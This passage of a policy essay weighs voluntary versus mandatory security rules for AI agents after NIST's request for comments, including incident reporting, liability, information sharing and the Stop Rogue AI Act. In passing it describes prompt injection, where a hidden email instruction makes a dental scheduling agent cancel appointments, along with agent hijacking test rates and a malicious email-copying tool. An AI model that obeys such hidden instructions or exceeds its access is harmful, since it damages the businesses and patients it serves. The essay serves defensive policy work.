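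BSA, the business software association, mainly wanted research. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it asked NIST to study how to verify agents' identities and how to keep cryptographic records of what each agent is allowed to do.

ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, BPI urge adoption of voluntary guidance for agentic AI use* (2026) reports that the American Bankers Association and the Bank Policy Institute want guidance to be voluntary and technology-neutral. But they also told NIST that guidance would help banks comply with their legal obligations, Cybersecurity Dive reports. Banks already answer to regulators, so a worked example from NIST would give them something to show an examiner. The two groups asked for material on dealing securely with outside parties, because more banks want agents to handle exchanges of assets.

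TechNet's main argument against mandates is that premature rules "could freeze security approaches in place" before anyone knows which work best. This is a good reason not to prescribe how agents should delegate tasks to each other, which nobody has settled, but a weaker reason not to require least privilege or audit logs, which security engineers have used for decades and TechNet itself recommends.

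Despite the uncertainty, NIST could publish guidance on the settled points now and revise it later. TechNet itself wants NIST to update its documents when new capabilities expose significant gaps. Guidelines are easier to revise than laws, which is an advantage of the voluntary approach.

The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *CEI Comments on NIST's Request for Information* proposes regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out new products under a regulator's supervision. TechNet also supports them. Sandboxes could give regulators evidence before they write rules, although the companies that volunteer are probably more careful than average.

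### The comparison with aviation

TechNet points to aviation, where it says regulators replaced uniform restrictions with rules that depend on risk and demonstrated safety. CCIA cites the Federal Aviation Administration's July 2025 changes for light-sport aircraft. The old rules capped the weight of most of these small planes at 1,320 pounds. The new ones drop that cap and limit the stall speed, the lowest speed at which the wings can hold the plane up. A designer can now add weight for a stronger frame as long as the plane still flies safely at low speed.

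The aviation example supports rules about outcomes but not voluntary ones, because a manufacturer can't sell a plane in this category without declaring that it meets standards the agency accepts. TechNet itself writes of "rules" and "requirements" set by regulators. It contrasts flexible guidelines with prescriptive mandates but doesn't discuss binding rules that leave the design open, as in aviation.

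Such a rule also needs a reliable measurement. Different test pilots can measure a plane's stall speed in flight and get similar answers. When NIST's center tested one agent's resistance to hijacking, attacks succeeded either 11 or 81 percent of the time, depending on which attacks the testers used. A binding limit on that number would mean little until testers agree on a method. A rule that one dental practice's agent can't read another practice's records would be much easier to check, because a tester can have the agent try to read them.

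The Future of Life Institute draws a different lesson from aviation, citing the industry's compulsory incident reports and independent investigations as a model for agents. US pilots can also choose to report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, and regulators usually waive the penalty if the mistake was unintentional. Agents could have a similar system, with compulsory reports for serious harm and protected voluntary reports for near misses.

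### The burden on small developers

The App Association's warning that guidance could shut out small developers is plausible, because much of the cost of following a detailed guideline is the same for a firm of any size. Paperwork and testing that cost $150,000 a year would take a quarter of the dental company's revenue if it earns $600,000, but only 0.015 percent of the revenue of a company that earns $1 billion.

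Wallsten and Oh Lam write that the App Association was the only filer to raise the effect on competition directly. But TechNet came close, warning that "pay to play" identity schemes, with expensive certificates or private registries, could shut out startups and open-source projects.

Rules about outcomes don't automatically help small firms. A large company can pay engineers to work out how to keep customers' records apart, while the dental company might prefer a list of settings to copy. The "practical examples" that the banking groups want would give small firms something to copy without requiring large firms to follow them.

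Lawmakers can also exempt small firms from binding rules. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would place its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. But revenue is a poor measure of the harm an agent can do. The dental company might serve 300 practices, and one hijacked agent with access to all of them could cancel thousands of appointments.

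### The case for compulsory reporting

If a hidden instruction in an email led the dental agent to cancel 40 appointments, the company might restore them, blame a technical fault and block the email's sender. Telling the public would embarrass the company and might drive customers away, while the main benefit would go to competitors whose agents have the same weakness.

The Future of Life Institute argues that such incentives make voluntary reporting "irreparably incomplete". It wants to require organizations above a set level of capability or deployment to file lightweight reports. A dedicated response team, either at CISA or in partnership with an industry group, would handle incidents involving agents. The proposal is modeled on a 2022 law that requires critical infrastructure operators to report serious cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours.

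The associations' best argument is weak against this proposal, because a duty to report incidents doesn't lock companies into a design. CCIA's more relevant objection is that mandatory public disclosures could give attackers a roadmap. Confidential reports to CISA would avoid most of that danger, and the agency could warn other companies without naming the victim.

The record since March only partly supports the institute. OpenAI and Anthropic published detailed accounts of their models' break-ins, and Anthropic searched its records for more cases. But these are large companies under close public scrutiny, and Hugging Face had detected the intruder in its systems before OpenAI came forward. Their behavior is weak evidence of what a small firm would do if only its customers noticed the problem and those customers didn't know an agent had caused it.

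Companies also can't report what they haven't noticed. Anthropic found its earliest case about six months after it happened. A reporting law would therefore work best alongside basic requirements for logging and monitoring, but these would make the law less lightweight than the institute suggests.

### Liability as an incentive

The institute calls clear liability the "most effective adoption driver" for security practices. Suppose the dental agent has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $2 million in losses to dentists and patients, and a $10,000 control would prevent them. The expected loss is $20,000 a year, so the control is worth buying. But the company saves $10,000 by going without it if the dentists and patients bear the loss, whereas buying the control is cheaper if the company has to pay.

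The institute thinks this may not require new legislation. It wants NIST to work with legal authorities to confirm that existing laws on negligence, consumer protection and computer fraud apply to companies whose agents cause harm. State attorneys general would clarify that developers, deployers and users can be liable, but agents can't. The institute also cites an Ohio bill that would deny AI systems legal personhood and stop companies from using underfunded AI subsidiaries to avoid paying damages.

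That last provision matters because a four-person company can't pay $2 million, so the threat of a lawsuit may not change its behavior much unless it has to carry insurance. Victims may also struggle to prove whether the model, the harness or the deployer's settings caused a loss. The institute offers no evidence that liability works better than other incentives.

TechNet partly agrees on who should be responsible. For purchases made through agents, it wants whoever controls each stage to be responsible for that stage, so a payment processor would answer for the payment and the agent's developer for the agent.

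Liability can also make companies more secretive. The dental company has another reason not to write an incident report if the report could lose it a lawsuit. This strengthens the institute's case for compulsory reporting, but it also means the law has to protect the reports. The 2022 law does this by keeping them out of evidence, although victims can still sue and prove the facts in other ways.

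The Computing Community Consortium, which represents computing researchers, wants NIST to create incentives for companies to design security in from the start. NIST has few incentives to offer, since it cannot fine companies or award damages. Its influence depends on how courts, buyers and insurers use its documents.

### Voluntary ways to share information

Several commenters proposed voluntary ways to share information. Wallsten and Oh Lam report that Lockheed Martin and the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, want an AI vulnerability database like the CVE list, which gives each publicly known software flaw its own number. The Agentic Futures Initiative wants to use information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs), through which companies in one industry warn each other about attacks. NIST could also act as a clearinghouse that combines incident reports from many industries, which would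 fit Anthropic's request that the agency help companies share incident data.

| Arrangement | What it would collect | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability database | Specific flaws that others can look up | Failures that nobody can trace to a specific flaw |
| Industry sharing group | Early warnings from similar companies | Patterns across several industries |
| Clearinghouse at NIST | Incidents from many industries | Anything companies prefer to hide |
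| Compulsory reports | Incidents above a set threshold | Smaller incidents and those nobody noticed |

A database would work well for a malicious tool like postmark-mcp, which secretly copied users' emails. An entry could name the package and the affected versions, so companies could remove it the same day. Prompt injection is harder to list, because an attacker can reword a hidden instruction endlessly and the underlying weakness affects many models. An industry group could still warn dental software companies that criminals were sending emails with hidden cancellation requests.

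Companies may hesitate to join such arrangements because antitrust law limits cooperation between competitors. The Competitive Enterprise Institute notes that the antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines on such cooperation in December 2024 and began asking in February 2026 what should replace them. The agencies' separate statement on sharing cyber threat information remained in force. Clearer rules would remove one reason companies give for not sharing information, but companies would still fear losing customers if they did.

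These voluntary arrangements would be useful even if reporting became compulsory. A bank that has just blocked an attack wants to warn other banks within the hour, and a government report would be too slow for that. Compulsory reports are better for measuring how common incidents are, because the companies with the most to hide can't opt out.

### How a voluntary standard becomes binding

Wallsten and Oh Lam argue that voluntary frameworks "rarely stay voluntary in effect". Suppose NIST recommends that an agent get approval before it cancels many appointments at once, and the dental company ignores the advice. The recommendation could affect the company in three ways:

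- **Negligence.** A practice that loses income sues, and its lawyer presents the NIST guideline as evidence of what a careful company would have done.
- **Procurement.** A government clinic buys only agents that follow the guideline, so the company can't bid.
- **Insurance.** An insurer asks whether the company follows the guideline, then charges more or refuses coverage.

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework has taken a similar path since NIST published it as voluntary guidance in 2014. A 2017 executive order told federal agencies to use it, and a 2018 Ohio law gave companies that follow it or similar frameworks a defense against some lawsuits over data breaches. Even CCIA, which opposes rigid rules, cites a Federal Trade Commission article that matches the framework to the commission's data security cases.

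Still, a court can find that a company took reasonable care without following a guideline, or that following it wasn't enough. A guideline's effect also depends on how specific it is. A court could apply "Get approval before canceling more than ten appointments" fairly directly, but the two sides could argue over what "maintain appropriate human oversight" requires. The broad outcomes that the associations favor would therefore probably bind companies less than detailed practices would.

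TechNet and CCIA both want the government to use its buying power to favor agents that are secure by design. In practice, they accept requirements for companies that choose to sell to the government but oppose the same requirements for everyone else.

Voluntary guidance also wouldn't stop one firm's design from becoming the standard if buyers and insurers demanded it. Wallsten and Oh Lam consider agent identity the clearest example of this risk. Guidance that states what an identity system must prove, and accepts any system that proves it, would reduce the winning firm's advantage. But agents from different companies would still need some common technical format to read each other's credentials.

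### The unfinished overlays

NIST has already begun adapting its SP 800-53 controls to AI through overlays, which is the kind of extension most commenters requested. An overlay for agents could tighten the least-privilege control by making access expire when the task ends and barring the agent from passing it on.

NIST plans five overlays, including one for single agents and one for systems of several agents. When it published a concept paper in August 2025, NIST said that organizations would not have to use the overlays and that it aimed to release the first public draft early in fiscal year 2026.

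That fiscal year ended on September 30, 2026. As of its last update on October 20, NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still listed no draft for agents, only the concept paper and an annotated outline for predictive AI, which makes forecasts or classifications rather than taking actions. That update also renamed the project to match the president's order on "Super Intelligence".

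NIST has moved faster on other documents. In October, NIST, NSA and CISA published practices for incidents in AI training and testing, less than three months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. The practices include notifying the government and sharing information publicly, but they are voluntary. In November, NIST released a draft taxonomy of attacks on agents, which it intends as a basis for future practice guides.

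The delay weakens one common argument for voluntary guidance, that it can keep up with technology better than regulation can. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because regulation might have taken even longer and the center has a small budget. But until the guidance exists, companies have to adapt SP 800-53 to agents themselves.

### The Stop Rogue AI Act

Congress has considered giving NIST a deadline. The Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026) announced that Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, had introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act on September 9. It would direct NIST to write standards that help organizations:

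- keep a continuous inventory of the agents on their systems;
- verify who built and who operates each one;
- monitor agents for prompt injection, data theft and actions outside their limits;
- deny or revoke an agent's access at any time.

*New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) adds that NIST would have a year after enactment to write the standards, which would cover tamper-proof logs. The standards would be voluntary for most organizations, but federal agencies and their contractors would have to build the safeguards into how they buy and deploy agents.

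The bill is therefore close to what TechNet and CCIA want from procurement. It also resembles the minimum engineering requirements that the Foundation for Defense of Democracies proposed for federal buyers. It would deliver less of what the Future of Life Institute wants, because neither the sponsor's summary nor Sabin mentions a general duty to report incidents or any change to liability.

The bill's supporters illustrate the concern about competition. They include GoDaddy, which sells domain names, and Infoblox, which sells software for managing the domain name system. Infoblox praised the bill for promoting agent discovery methods built on that system. A company that proposed a different basis for agent identity would start at a disadvantage, though this is less worrying than a standard built on one firm's private registry, because no single company owns the domain name system.

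On September 21, IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026) reported only that the two lawmakers had introduced the bill. Sabin had warned that other AI bills were making little progress. The two lawmakers' bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, although they could reintroduce it.

Other lawmakers want stronger powers. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) describes a bill that would require top AI firms to report incidents and let the Department of Homeland Security order them to shut down dangerous models. Sabin reports that Senator Mark Warner's bill would have the Federal Trade Commission create independent bodies to vet companies that sell agents. Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* describes another bill, which would require independent audits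 of large developers.

These bills would bind different companies. An audit of a large developer might improve the model inside the dental agent, but it wouldn't check whether the dental company had given the agent too much access. The Stop Rogue AI Act targets that problem more directly, though only for organizations that do business with the government or choose to follow the standards.

### How to tell whether voluntary guidance works

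Independent testers could pick companies at random and check whether they can list all their agents, cut off an agent's access within minutes and produce a usable log. They would need to do this before NIST publishes its guidance and again a year or two later. A count of companies that claim to follow the guidance would be weak evidence, because such claims are easy to make.

If the Stop Rogue AI Act passed, testers could also compare federal contractors with similar companies not bound by the standards. Suppose the share that can quickly cut off an agent rose from 40 to 80 percent among contractors and from 35 to 70 percent among the other companies. The requirement would have added little, which would favor keeping guidance voluntary. If the second group rose only from 35 to 45 percent, the case for a wider mandate would be much stronger. The comparison would understate the mandate's effect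 if contractors demanded the same safeguards from suppliers in the second group.

Testing the institute's claim about hidden incidents requires a second source of information, such as insurance claims. Suppose insurers know of 200 serious agent incidents in a year, and only 30 of them, or 15 percent, appear in the voluntary reports. If the two sources are independent, the reports should also include about 15 percent of all incidents, so 150 reported incidents would imply a total of about 1,000. The sources probably aren't fully independent, since a large incident is more likely to appear in both, so the true total would probably be higher.

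If companies voluntarily reported only a small share of incidents, that would support compulsory reporting, especially if the unreported incidents were more embarrassing or expensive than the reported ones. A new legal duty to report would be harder to justify if voluntary reports captured most serious incidents, including those at small companies.

The same tests should apply to mandates. If contractors produced every required document but testers could hijack their agents as easily as before, the requirement would have added paperwork without improving security. If contractors kept using an outdated control because their contracts named it, while other companies moved to a better one, TechNet would have been right to warn about freezing methods too early.
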